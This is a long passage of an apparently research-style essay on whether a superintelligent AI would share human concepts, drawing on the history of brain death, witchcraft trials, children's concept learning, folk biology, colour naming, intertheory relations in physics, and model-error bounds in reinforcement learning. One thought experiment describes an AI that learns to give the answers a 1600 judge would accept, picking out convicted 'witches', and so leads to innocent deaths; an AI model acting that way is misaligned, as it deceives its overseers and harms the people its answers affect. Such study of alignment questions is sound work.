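Semmelweis and his opponents could count deaths because they agreed about who was dead. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, explains that this had always been easy because the brain died within minutes once the heart and breathing stopped, so the heartbeat was an accurate enough sign. In the terms of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, death was close to a natural latent. Anyone could infer it from the breath, the pulse or the eyes, and someone who already knew that a person was dead learned little more from checking these signs.

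Mechanical ventilators separated these signs by keeping blood and oxygen moving in people whose brains no longer worked. An Arkansas court faced a related question in 1958. A car crash had killed a husband immediately and left his wife in a coma for 17 days before she died. A petitioner argued that both had died in the crash, because neither regained consciousness. The court dismissed the petition and held that someone who is breathing is not dead, even if unconscious.

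Ten years later, the Harvard committee proposed the opposite for patients with no detectable brain activity. Such a patient does not respond even to intense pain, has no reflexes, and makes no attempt to breathe when doctors turn the ventilator off for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity confirms the diagnosis. Doctors must rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs as causes, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. The committee gave two practical reasons: the burden of caring for such patients, and the legal trouble the old definition could cause for organ transplants. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog says the committee was confident it could identify permanent unconsciousness but tentative about calling it death.

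The law followed within a few years. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes the case of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain injury. Surgeons in Virginia removed his heart in 1968 without his family's consent. They won the resulting lawsuit in 1972 on the grounds that the state of his brain meant he was already dead. By then, Kansas had passed the first law to recognise brain death, at the request of a transplant programme. Under the 1981 Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for all US states, people are dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain".

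The commission behind the Act denied that it had created a second kind of death. *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2009) recounts that the commission compared a doctor to someone looking through a window to see whether anybody is in a room. In this comparison, a ventilator draws a curtain across the usual window, so the doctor has to look into the same room through another one. If this is right, the ventilator changed how doctors detect death but not the concept of death.

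Others thought people were using more than one concept of death. The philosopher Robert Veatch argued that consciousness is what matters about a human being, so someone who has lost it forever is dead even if they still breathe without help. Another philosopher, Richard Roelofs, replied that nobody doubts that a frog survives the removal of its higher brain, and asked why humans should be different. At the other extreme, the doctor Paul Byrne and two colleagues held that the brain must be physically destroyed before a person counts as dead, because a brain that has merely stopped might start again. Clinton reports that the Act's drafters deliberately took no position on the philosophical questions, so that as many states as possible would accept it.

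The comparison with windows also relied on a factual claim, that a body without a working brain soon stops functioning as a whole. *The Enigma of Brain Death* argues that this turned out to be false, because bodies can stay biologically alive for years after the diagnosis. It blames this discovery for the failure to agree on a revision of the Act, which was attempted from 2020 to 2023. According to *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022), the revisers also had to decide whether a brain that still releases a hormone controlling the body's water has lost "all functions". The standard tests do not check for the release of this hormone. Another question was whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". If doctors could restart a heart but have decided not to, it has stopped permanently but not irreversibly.

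New Jersey lets people reject brain death on religious grounds, as *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains. A patient who is legally alive there could therefore be legally dead in another state. In June 2026, the parents of a two-year-old girl who had nearly drowned sued a Houston hospital to stop it from testing her for brain death, as Ma (2026) reported in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny*.

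Surgeons have introduced a procedure that again separates the signs of death. After a donor's heart has stopped and doctors have declared death, they pump blood through the other organs to preserve them but block its flow to the brain. It is unclear whether this donor is dead if death means the permanent loss of circulation, but if it means the permanent loss of brain function, the donor is dead as long as the block works. Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues surveyed about 40 experts from 18 countries for *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (2026). At least three quarters agreed that death should mean the permanent absence of brain function, but they agreed on far fewer of the practical details. Most of the panel had long experience of organ donation, so their agreement may not reflect wider opinion. Stein (2026) reports in *An organ transplant controversy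 tests 'the dead donor rule'* that some bioethicists still object to the procedure despite new guidelines.

People used "death" for several losses that came together, so nobody had to choose which one the word meant. Better physiology can settle how long a body will last on a ventilator and whether consciousness could return, but not which of those losses people meant. Newton's "mass" also split into two concepts, but a physicist can use either concept and say which, while a surgeon deciding whether to remove a heart has to act on one meaning of "death".

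A superintelligence would be in the same position as the surgeon. It could predict the patient's every heartbeat, and what Veatch, Byrne and the Arkansas judges would each say about the patient, without finding one human concept of death that covers the case. Such cases are rare, since the old signs of death still occur together in almost all deaths. The exceptions matter mainly because they include many organ donors.

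### Witchcraft

The concept of a witch disappeared rather than split, and so did the decisions people based on it. Between about 1450 and 1750, European courts executed roughly 40,000 to 60,000 people, most of them women, on charges of harming others by supernatural means. The harms were often real. Children fell ill, cattle died and storms ruined crops. But nothing in any later theory corresponds to the power witches were thought to have, so "witch" is harder to translate than "phlogiston", which at least referred to hydrogen in some experiments.

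In the 1930s the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa used the idea of witchcraft. When a granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade, the Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports. Witchcraft explained why it fell when those particular people were underneath. A modern engineer would call the timing a coincidence and offer no other explanation for it.

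Many European judges stopped convicting people of witchcraft before they had a better theory of disease. They still believed in witches but had come to doubt that anyone could prove the crime. In Salem, Massachusetts, in 1692, a court accepted testimony that the spirit of an accused person had appeared to the witness, and 19 people were hanged. The next year a new court disregarded such testimony and acquitted nearly everyone it tried. In 1735 the British Parliament abolished the crime of witchcraft and made it an offence to pretend to have magical powers.

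Suppose a judge in 1600 had owned a capable AI and told it to find the witches in his district. If the AI understood the instruction as the judge did, it would have reported that there were none. If it had learned the word from court verdicts, it could have become good at picking out the people whom courts convicted, such as unpopular old women whose neighbours had lost cattle. The judge would have checked its answers against his own and been satisfied. This second AI is the human simulator from Del Rivo's discussion, and its answers would have led to the deaths of innocent people. The judge's deeper aim of protecting the district from harm would still have made sense in a more accurate model of the world, but his instruction to find witches would not. We may be giving AI systems instructions with the same flaw.

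### Children's concepts

Every child goes through changes of concept too. Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, studied one of them for her book *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985). She told young children, older children and adults about an organ that was new to the children, such as the spleen. She told some that people have one and others that dogs have one, then asked which other animals, plants and objects had one.

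Four-year-olds who were told that people have the organ often said that other animals had it too, and said so more often the more an animal resembled a person. Those who were told that dogs have it seldom said that other animals, or even people, had it. Ten-year-olds and adults showed little of this asymmetry. Carey concluded that young children understand animals by comparing them with people, and that they have no concept of a living thing that covers both animals and plants. Many of them deny that a tree is alive. By about ten, most children put animals and plants in a single category.

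Later work showed that the starting point depends on experience. Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and their colleagues repeated the experiment with Maya children in Mexico and with rural children in Wisconsin, including members of the Menominee nation. These children, who knew more about animals, mostly did not use people as the model for other animals. Using people as the model, which Carey had taken for a normal stage of development, seems to have been partly a result of growing up in a city. This fits the view that learners often differ because they have seen different things.

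Children's concept of weight changes in the opposite direction, splitting into the two concepts adults have, weight and density. Many young children say that a grain of rice weighs nothing, which makes sense if weight is how heavy something feels in the hand. In interviews published in 2005, Carol Smith, Gregg Solomon and Carey asked pupils in the third to sixth grades whether repeatedly halving a number, or a piece of matter, would ever get to zero. Children who understood that a number can be halved forever were much more likely to understand that a piece of matter, however small, still takes up space and has weight. The two ideas seem to develop together, so a child may not be able to correct one without the other.

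Adults and children cooperate in spite of this. If a child wants something "heavy" that will sink in the bath, an adult will offer a marble, which is light but dense. The adult can tell from the child's purpose that the relevant concept is density rather than weight. Purpose helps less with brain death, because families, transplant surgeons and churches want different things from the definition. Unlike an AI, children have human brains and adults who correct them, so although they come to share our concepts, this is only modest evidence that a machine would.

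### Birds, plants and colours

People in different cultures often form the same concepts without learning them from one another. In 1928 the zoologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea and distinguished 137 species. The local people had 136 names for them. In the 1960s Jared Diamond found a similarly close match among the Fore, who live elsewhere in New Guinea.

Birds of one species rarely breed with those of another, so song, plumage, size and nest vary together, and there are few intermediate cases. A hunter who hears the song can predict the plumage. Bird species are therefore close to natural latents, and a machine with only recordings of song, or only DNA, would probably find most of the same groups we do.

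The match is weaker for plants and for larger groups. Brent Berlin, an anthropologist who worked with the Tzeltal Maya in Mexico, at first reported that their plant names corresponded poorly to botanists' species, but changed his mind after more fieldwork. Atran and colleagues asked Itza' Maya in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort mammals, and both grouped them similarly to scientists. But when they guessed which animals would share a disease, the Itza' relied more than the students on which animals live near or eat each other. The Kalam of New Guinea do not classify the cassowary, a large flightless bird, as a bird.

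Needs also determine which distinctions people bother to make. The Tzeltal have few names for adult butterflies but many for caterpillars, some of which they eat and some of which eat their crops. An oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine, so trees do not form a single branch of plant evolution. Botanists have long known this and still use the word "tree", because tall woody plants provide timber and shade whatever their ancestry. A superintelligence with no use for timber or shade might have little reason to use the concept, though it could easily work out which plants are trees.

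Colours are a different case, because wavelengths of light form a continuous range with no gap between green and blue. The World Color Survey, which began in the 1970s, tested speakers of 110 unwritten languages, with about 25 speakers for most languages. Each person named 330 coloured chips and chose the best examples of each name. In 2003 Paul Kay and Terry Regier calculated the centre of each colour term and found that the centres from different languages lay much closer together than in randomly shifted versions of the data. Many fell near the colours that English speakers call red, yellow, green and blue.

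The boundaries of colour categories vary more than their centres. Many languages use one word for green and blue, and Russian has two basic words for what English calls blue. The Berinmo of Papua New Guinea draw a boundary within what English calls green. Still, the agreement is striking for a continuous range, and much of it most likely arises because people have similar eyes, with three types of colour-sensitive cell where most birds have four. A machine with a different camera would have no reason to arrive at our colours from light alone and would have to learn them from us. The survey is therefore good evidence that people agree with one another, but much weaker evidence that other minds would agree with them.

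Bird species are a more stable concept than death because nothing has yet filled the gaps between them. If engineers could produce any intermediate between two species, song and feathers would no longer predict each other, and species names would become unreliable, as the signs of death did. The same could happen to "person". At present one body, one set of memories and one legal identity go together, so nobody has to decide which of them a promise binds. If a superintelligence copied a mind into a computer, two beings would remember making the same promise, and people would have to decide whether it binds one or both.

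## Whether approximate agreement between successive models implies convergence

Close agreement between each theory and the next does not guarantee that a sequence of theories converges, or that our concepts would survive in whatever theory it converged on. This weakens a hopeful argument from the history of physics. New theories in physics have largely given nearly the same answers as the old ones wherever the old ones worked, so they seem to be converging. According to the argument, a superintelligence would have made further progress of the same kind, and its model should therefore reproduce ours much as Einstein's reproduces Newton's.

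### Where Newton's formula is good enough

In Newton's physics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². In special relativity it has (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). For speeds below c, the relativistic formula equals Newton's multiplied by a series of corrections:

½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …).

Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, uses Newton's formula for kinetic energy as an example of a law that approximately survives a change of theory. At a tenth of the speed of light, the formula's result is about 0.75% too low. At half the speed of light it is 19% too low, and at nine tenths the true energy is about 3.2 times the Newtonian value. An engineer who can accept an error of 1% can use the formula up to about 11.5% of the speed of light, far faster than any spacecraft has travelled.

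We can calculate this error only because we have Einstein's formula. Newton's formula doesn't include the speed of light, so nobody could have used it to find the speed at which it goes wrong. We usually can't tell from our best current models where they will fail either.

Hartmann discusses Newton da Costa and Steven French's principle that a theory which has proved good enough in some domain will always remain good enough there. He doubts it, because a new theory can reveal that the old one's successful domain was smaller than people thought.

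### How far apart two accurate models can be

One can estimate how much a superintelligence would disagree with us without knowing any history. Choose a measure of the distance between two models' predictions for a given situation, such that a detour through a third model is never shorter than the direct route. Let h be the distance from the human model to the truth, and a the smaller distance from the AI's model to the truth. The distance D between the two models must then satisfy

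h − a ≤ D ≤ h + a.

Suppose a bridge can bear 100 tonnes and engineers estimate 90. If the AI's estimate is off by 1 tonne, it is either 99 or 101, so it differs from the engineers' by 9 or 11. As the AI's error shrinks to zero, this difference approaches 10 tonnes, which is the engineers' error. A perfect modeller would therefore disagree with us by exactly the amount of our own error, which is zero where we are right.

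If an AI's model is accurate, it will agree closely with ours about the melting point of lead, where our error is tiny. Where our error is large, we should want the AI to disagree with us, since an adviser that repeats our mistakes is of little use. But it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the AI's better knowledge or from a mistake of its own. If doctors give an operation an 80% chance of success and an AI gives it 60%, at least one of them must be wrong by 10 points or more, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

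How much small differences between successive models can add up to depends on how they are measured. If the measure is the largest gap between two models' probabilities, which Blackwell and Dubins used, the difference between the first and third models is never more than the sum of the two steps between them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to what training usually minimises, can exceed that sum. Suppose three models give a coin a 50%, a 25% and a 10% chance of landing heads. The divergence is 0.21 bits from the first to the second and 0.13 from the second to the third, but 0.74 from the first to the third, more than twice the sum. Averages can also mislead, because a model with an average error of 0.1% could be completely wrong in one case out of a thousand.

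The inequality applies only to predictions, so it avoids a problem that Hartmann raises for convergent realism. Convergent realism needs a measure of how far an entire theory is from the truth, and philosophers disagree about whether a satisfactory one exists. But because the inequality applies only to predictions, it cannot show that two models share any concepts. The two learners who predicted coin tosses identically are at distance zero, even though one had a concept of bias and the other had only a tally.

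### Small revisions that never settle

Suppose scientists repeatedly revise a quantity upwards, and the nth revision is 1/n. By the hundredth revision, successive values differ by only 0.01, but the next hundred revisions add about 0.69 in total, the two hundred after that add about the same again, and the quantity grows without limit. If the nth revision is instead 1/2ⁿ, all the later revisions together add no more than the latest one did, and the revisions never total more than 1. The revisions shrink in both cases, so shrinking revisions alone don't guarantee convergence. The values converge if, for every margin, however small, all the values beyond some point lie within that margin of one another, no matter how many revisions separate them.

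To show that scientific revisions shrink fast enough to converge, we would want a long series of answers to one fixed question, with each revision smaller than the last by at least some constant factor. Predictions of Mars's position come close to this. Tables based on Copernicus's theory sometimes misplaced the planet by nearly five degrees, while Kepler's were usually right to within about a sixth of a degree. Einstein's correction to Newton's theory turns the orbit of Mars by only about 1.35 arcseconds a century. This series is short, but the changes have shrunk so quickly that a superintelligence would almost certainly agree with us about where Mars will be next year.

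A measured value can also look settled when it is wrong. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and arrived at 299,776 km a second, with an error of about 4. Within ten years, new methods gave a value of about 299,792, which differed from his by four times the stated error. Successive results can agree because experimenters share a method, or because they stop looking for mistakes once they get the answer they expect.

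The size of a change in theory usually depends on which predictions are compared. The change from Newton to Einstein altered the predicted kinetic energy of a cricket ball by about one part in a hundred trillion, and that of a particle at nine tenths of light speed by a factor of 3.2. Each new theory also lets people ask new questions, and the largest revisions tend to concern those. Answers to old questions can therefore converge even if theories as a whole do not. Hartmann reports the philosopher Michael Redhead's speculation that there may be no final theory, only an endless series of deeper levels. A superintelligence whose theories were several levels deeper than ours could still agree with us about Mars.

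Close agreement between each model and the next does not guarantee that the last agrees closely with the first. If each of ten successive models gives answers up to 1% higher than the one before, the last model's answers can be more than 10% higher than the original's. After a hundred such steps, they can be 2.7 times as high. If developers compared one AI system with people and then compared each later system only with its predecessor, every comparison could show close agreement while the systems drifted far from human judgement.

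### What a new theory has to keep

Heinz Post, a philosopher of science, turned the premise of the hopeful argument into a principle in 1971. His *general correspondence principle* requires an acceptable new theory to turn into its predecessor under the conditions in which tests have confirmed the predecessor well. In the notation that Hartmann uses,

S* = T(L | Q),

where S* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory, L is the new theory, Q is a condition that restricts it, and T is a translation between their vocabularies. For kinetic energy, L is the relativistic formula, Q says that the body moves slowly, and T translates "rest mass" as Newton's "mass". Even then the two sides are equal only approximately.

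One of Post's favourite examples was the periodic table. Chemists ordered the elements long before quantum mechanics, which explained the order without changing it. Post thought that no later revolution would change it either. Looking back over 300 years, he found only one clear exception to his principle. Quantum mechanics does not strictly reduce to classical mechanics. He attributed this to a flaw in the theory, which he supposed was incomplete. Hartmann calls that ironic, since quantum mechanics is the best theory we have.

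Other exceptions are less dramatic. Kuhn pointed out that a new theory can lose explanations that the old one had. Chemists who believed in phlogiston said that metals resemble one another because they all contain it, and Lavoisier's chemistry at first had no replacement for this explanation. Hans Radder noted that some equations in a new theory do not correspond to anything in the old one. For example, Einstein's E = mc² for a body at rest stays the same however slowly the surrounding bodies move, and Newton's mechanics has no corresponding equation. Radder's *Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle* (1991) concludes that the principle applies only within limits.

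Psillos's warning that equations may survive because of how scientists work applies to Post's principle too. Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, suggests that the principle is really advice to keep as much of a refuted theory as the data allow. A system that built its theories from scratch would have no reason to follow that advice.

Philosophers use the word *reduction* for at least two relations between theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* credits Thomas Nickles with separating them in 1973. In one, a theory explains another that describes the same things at a different level, as the theory of molecules explains the laws of heat. In the other, a new theory yields its predecessor in a limit or by approximation, as relativity yields Newton's mechanics at low speeds. Nickles thought the second kind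 showed why the old theory had worked and helped people construct the new one, but did not have to explain the old theory's concepts.

Even a standard example of the first kind is approximate. Galileo held that falling bodies near the ground all have the same constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration decreases with height, by about 0.003% at 100 metres and 11% at 400 km. The two laws therefore strictly contradict each other, and one can derive only an approximation of Galileo's law from Newton's.

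In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a weaker definition of reduction, which requires only that the new theory explain every observation the old one explained. According to the encyclopedia entry, the oxygen theory reduces the phlogiston theory by that standard. But the definition gives no reason to keep using the old theory, because it requires agreement in prediction without requiring that the concepts of one theory be translatable into those of the other.

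Two successive theories can agree closely on one set of measurements and still describe the world differently. In 1913 Niels Bohr described the hydrogen atom as an electron circling the nucleus in one of a fixed set of orbits, and calculated the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. Quantum mechanics gives almost the same colours but has no orbits. The two theories also disagree about quantities that the colours do not reveal. In the atom's lowest state, Bohr's electron has one unit of angular momentum, a measure of its motion around the nucleus, while in quantum mechanics it has none.

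Hartmann lists seven kinds of correspondence between successive theories, ranging from a shared word to a shared mathematical structure, and argues that no single rule covers them all. Saunders defends a stronger continuity in *To What Physics Corresponds* (1993). He observes that in Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, without the equant, any planet's motion is a sum of steadily rotating terms. Physicists still use such sums to analyse vibrations and signals, so Ptolemy's mathematics remains in use although his astronomy has been abandoned. But Saunders confines his claim to highly mathematical theories of motion and fields, and thinks it unlikely to hold elsewhere in science. Hartmann objects that Saunders counts only the parts that survived as significant. Even if that objection fails, Saunders's defence does not extend to most of the concepts people use to state their goals.

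### Limits that are not smooth

The relativistic formula approaches Newton's smoothly as speeds fall. Many other theories do not approach their predecessors in this way. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with the same title, by the philosopher Robert Batterman, explains the difference with two equations. As ε shrinks to zero, the two solutions of

x² + x − 9ε = 0

move smoothly to 0 and −1, which are the solutions when ε is exactly zero. By contrast,

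εx² + x − 9 = 0

has two solutions whenever ε is above zero, but only one, x = 9, when ε is zero. With ε = 0.001 the solutions are about 8.92 and −1,009, and with ε = 0.0001 they are about 8.99 and −10,009. One approaches 9, and the other runs off to infinity. A *singular limit* is one in which the result at zero differs in kind from every result just before zero.

*Singular Limits* (Berry, 2002) illustrates this with a maggot in an apple. The smaller the piece of maggot left in the apple, the more of it one has probably eaten, so finding none at all ought to be the worst case. Berry, a physicist, says that limits in physics are usually singular. One of his subjects is how the wave theory of light relates to the ray theory. A rainbow appears where raindrops focus many rays along a curve, called a *caustic*. The ray theory predicts infinite brightness there. The wave theory predicts a finite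 brightness with a pattern of fine bands, sometimes visible just inside the main bow. The bands become narrower as the wavelength shrinks, but at zero wavelength there are none.

Batterman argues that neither theory fully explains the rainbow alone. He considers the wave theory more fundamental, but thinks that explaining the bands also requires the pattern of rays they surround. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his book *The Devil in the Details* describes three domains: ordinary wave behaviour, rays alone, and a border region of tiny wave patterns along the caustics. If he is right, the old concept of a ray remains useful to someone who has the better theory, which is mildly encouraging for agreement in use. But it also means that we can't recover the older theory's concepts simply by letting a number in the better theory's equations become small.

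Critics accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. Wayne (2012) argues in *Emergence and singular limits* that the basic theory can fully explain the behaviour of an electrical oscillator even though the oscillator's equations have a singular limit. There is a similar dispute about boiling. In the theory of heat, certain quantities jump when water turns to steam, but in the theory of molecules they can jump only if the number of molecules is infinite. A kettle holds more than 10²⁵ molecules, which makes the change so steep that no instrument could distinguish it from a jump. The critics seem right that a singular limit does not prevent prediction. A superintelligence that modelled only waves and molecules could predict rainbows and boiling kettles, but it would have to construct the concepts "ray" and "boiling", and it might not find them worth constructing.

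### Newton's theory in Einstein's geometry

General relativity raises a further difficulty, because it is not obvious what it would mean for curved spacetime to turn into Newton's force. In the 1920s the mathematician Élie Cartan rewrote Newton's theory in geometric language. In the result, *Newton–Cartan theory*, matter curves spacetime according to

R_ab = 4πρ t_a t_b,

where R_ab describes the curvature, ρ is the density of matter, and t_a measures the passage of time. Falling bodies follow the straightest available paths, as they do in Einstein's theory. But every observer still shares the same time, and the theory measures time and distance separately, whereas Einstein's measures both with a single quantity.

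Jürgen Ehlers used this version to develop a framework in 1981 that contains both theories. According to the *Editorial Note to: On the Newtonian Limit of Einstein's Theory of Gravitation* (2019), the framework covers families of solutions to Einstein's equations that converge to Newtonian ones as a constant representing the speed of light grows without limit. The real speed of light is fixed, so physicists usually interpret the limit as describing bodies that move slowly compared with light.

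According to *Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* (2017), sequences of relativistic models that meet certain conditions converge to Newtonian models. This does not imply that every relativistic model has a unique Newtonian counterpart, or that every Newtonian model is the limit of relativistic ones. In a world with one dimension of space and one of time, the limit fails altogether.

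Einstein's theory of gravity converges to Cartan's version of Newton's theory, which uses curved spacetime. It gives the same orbits as Newton's own version, and anyone who knows both can translate between them. Sceptics about shared concepts rightly point out that Newton would not have recognised this version. He had no concept of curved spacetime, and later mathematicians supplied one partly so that the limit would make sense. This does not show that the agreement is artificial, but it does show that translation can take a great deal of work, in this case by people who understood both theories and wanted to connect them.

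The limit also depends on what one means by "close". If a staircase climbs one metre over a horizontal distance of one metre, a builder can bring it as close as one likes to a straight ramp by making the steps small enough. But a carpet that covers every step is always 2 metres long, while a carpet for the ramp would be about 1.41 metres. The staircases converge to the ramp in position but not in length. Fletcher (2019), in *On the Reduction of General Relativity to Newtonian Gravitation*, makes the same point about spacetimes: one has to choose which observable quantities the limit should approximate well, and a more demanding choice gives a stricter notion of convergence. Fletcher works through several Newtonian limits that differ in this choice.

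A superintelligence could closely match human forecasts of prices, votes and illnesses and still disagree with us about something we had not thought to compare. We can at least compare models case by case. *Theory Reduction in Physics* (Rosaler 2013) proposes an account of reduction based on models of particular systems, such as one planet's orbit, so it need not connect two whole theories at once.

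Passing more tests does not guarantee shared concepts either. *Gravity between Newton and Einstein* (2019) extends Newtonian gravity so that clocks run at different rates in different places, but it does not give light its special role in limiting what can influence what. The theory still passes the three classical tests of general relativity: the turning of Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight by the Sun, and the effect of gravity on the colour of light. Someone using only these tests could not tell whether a student had learned Einstein's account of cause and effect.

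### Whether temperature depends on the observer

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Critics object that getting from molecules to temperature requires choices that nature does not determine.

Their main example is *entropy*, which in Ludwig Boltzmann's version measures how many detailed arrangements of a gas's molecules fit what we observe of the gas as a whole. The molecules' positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. Physicists therefore divide the range of possibilities into small cells, a step they call *coarse-graining*, and count the cells instead. They choose the size of the cells, and the entropy depends on that choice.

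For temperature, this particular choice turns out to be harmless. Each molecule has three coordinates of position and three of momentum. Halving the width of the cells in all six directions gives 2⁶ = 64 times as many cells per molecule, which adds the same fixed amount to the entropy however hot the gas is. Temperature T depends only on how the entropy S changes when the gas gains energy E at constant volume:

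1/T = dS/dE.

A fixed amount has no effect on the change, so observers who choose different small cells will calculate the same temperature.

The choice of which atoms to treat as identical does make a difference. Suppose a partition separates two kinds of neon atom, one slightly heavier than the other, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, an observer who cannot tell the two kinds apart will say that the entropy stays the same. An observer with a membrane that lets only one kind through will say that it rises, and could have obtained useful work from the mixing. The physicist Edwin Jaynes concluded from cases like this that entropy depends on which differences an observer can detect and control. A superintelligence with finer instruments than ours might therefore assign different entropies and find usable energy where we see none, even though it would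 measure the same temperatures.

A separate objection is that temperature is not the same thing in every material. In a thin gas it is proportional to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but that definition can't apply to radiation, which has no molecules. Sklar argued in 1993 that this prevents a simple reduction of heat to mechanics, though several philosophers disagree. Temperature still plays the same role in each case: two things have the same temperature if no heat flows between them when they touch. In a closed oven that has reached an even heat, the air, the walls and the radiation all give the same reading. That seems to make temperature a better candidate for a shared concept, since learners who study quite different materials would all find it. But while the oven is still heating, the air and the walls differ, so it has no single temperature.

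### Why unknown physics often makes little difference

The best reply to these doubts comes from *effective theories*, which describe what happens within a limited range of sizes or energies and leave out the rest. Nineteenth-century engineers calculated how steel beams bend without knowing what steel is made of. They needed only a few measured numbers, such as the steel's stiffness, and Batterman remarks on how safe the resulting equations have proved. The atoms affect the beam almost entirely through those numbers, so a beam made of another material with the same numbers would bend in the same way.

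In particle physics, *effective field theory* makes this precise. Suppose creating an undiscovered heavy particle takes an energy M, and an experiment uses a much smaller energy E. Part of the particle's influence changes numbers that physicists already have to measure. The rest is typically of order (E/M)² or smaller. Physicists call this *decoupling*, because low-energy processes become almost independent of high-energy details.

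In Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive beta decay, for example, four particles meet at a single point. We now know that a heavy particle, the W boson, passes between them. Creating one takes about 80,000 million electronvolts of energy, while a typical beta decay releases about one million. Leaving out the W boson causes an error of roughly the square of the ratio of these energies, about 1.6 in ten billion, so Fermi could omit a particle that nobody would detect for another half-century. Unlike Newton's formula for kinetic energy, Fermi's theory also shows that it must fail at high energies. At energies a few hundred thousand times higher than those of beta decay, it gives probabilities greater than 1, which is impossible, so something new had to appear before that point.

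This supports the hopeful argument much more strongly than a list of past successes does, because it explains why the successes happened and estimates how large the errors should be. Whatever deeper physics a superintelligence discovered, it would have to agree with us about beams and beta decay to within those errors. It would also have reason to use our equations for beams, since they take far less computation than tracking individual atoms.

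However, because of the same insensitivity, many different high-energy theories give nearly identical results at low energies. If a superintelligence agrees with us about beams, we still know very little about what it thinks they are ultimately made of, though this hardly matters for most human purposes.

Decoupling also requires that the effects of small-scale events stay small. A single radioactive decay has no noticeable effect on a room unless someone connects a detector to a bomb. Living things and machines contain many mechanisms that amplify small events in this way, and a change to a single DNA molecule can eventually kill a person. A superintelligence could design devices that amplify more of these events, and physics that we had safely ignored would then affect everyday life.

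Physicists can check that E/M is small before they trust an effective theory. We know of no quantity that does the same for concepts such as consent or harm by staying small while the concept works well and growing as it begins to fail. So people find the limits of such a concept only when they meet a case it does not fit, as doctors did with death when ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped functioning.

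## When a small difference between models changes the decision

Two models that nearly agree will usually recommend the same action, or actions that are about equally good. A theorem makes this precise for plans whose results people can judge step by step. The theorem is less reassuring when someone searches a huge number of plans with a model that is accurate only on average, and it does not apply when the models disagree about the things the goal refers to.

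### Small errors in long plans

*Reinforcement learning* is the study of agents that learn which actions earn the most reward. These agents often plan with an imperfect model of their surroundings. In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the *simulation lemma*, which limits how far the reward such a model predicts for a plan can be from the plan's actual reward. Lobel and Parr proved the tightest possible version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

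Suppose a plan earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each of H steps. Two models have the same list of states and actions and agree about the rewards. But in any state, after any action, their probabilities for what happens next may differ by up to d. Their estimates of the plan's total reward then differ by at most

H − (1 − (1 − d)^H) / d.

The proof tracks the overlap between the two forecasts. They start identical, and at each step at least a share 1 − d of the overlap survives, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − d)^t. Only the part that no longer overlaps can cause a difference in reward, and that difference is at most 1 per step. Adding up the bounds on the difference at each step gives the formula.

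If d is 0.001, the estimates for a plan of 10 steps can differ by at most 0.45% of the plan's maximum earnings. The limit is 4.8% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 steps and 90% for 10,000 steps. Two models can differ by this much. For example, a machine might earn 1 a day and never break down under one model, but have a 0.1% chance each day of breaking down for good under another. Its expected earnings over 1,000 days are 1,000 under the first model and 632 under the second, which is the largest difference the formula allows.

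If two models' estimates of a plan's value never differ by more than ε, then the plan chosen using one model is at most 2ε worse than the best plan, as measured by the other. The first model's estimate may be ε too high for the chosen plan and ε too low for a better one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds that the choice cannot change if the best option beats the next best by more than 2ε. In the example with 100 steps, a lead of about 10 points out of 100 is enough. With 1,000 steps, the lead would have to be about 740 out of 1,000, so the lemma guarantees very little.

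If one of the two models is ours and the other is a superintelligence's, the difference d between them would not be small everywhere, because an accurate AI's model has to differ from ours by roughly the amount of our error.

The lemma also requires d to hold in every state and for every action, while tests usually measure a model's average error in situations someone has tried. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that uses the average error. It adds a term for how far the new plan departs from the behaviour that produced the data, and this term may be large for an ingenious plan.

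*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a small error changes the decision. A model fits a straight line to the effects of a treatment that can vary in strength. The line can be very accurate on average, but it peaks at the strongest treatment, which in fact has no effect. If a drug stopped working only in the top 1% of its dose range, testing a randomly chosen dose would miss the problem 99% of the time, but someone who used the line to find the best dose would choose the highest one.

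### Choosing the best of a million plans

A system that searches for the best plan will favour plans that its model overrates. How much this matters depends on how often the model makes very large errors.

Suppose the true values of a million plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An AI scores each plan, and its scores differ from the true values by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 4.89. Noise contributes about 1% of the variance in the scores (0.01 out of 1.01), so about 1% of the highest score, or 0.05, is noise, and that plan's true value is about 4.84. The best plan available has a true value of about 4.86, so choosing by the AI's scores loses only about 0.02.

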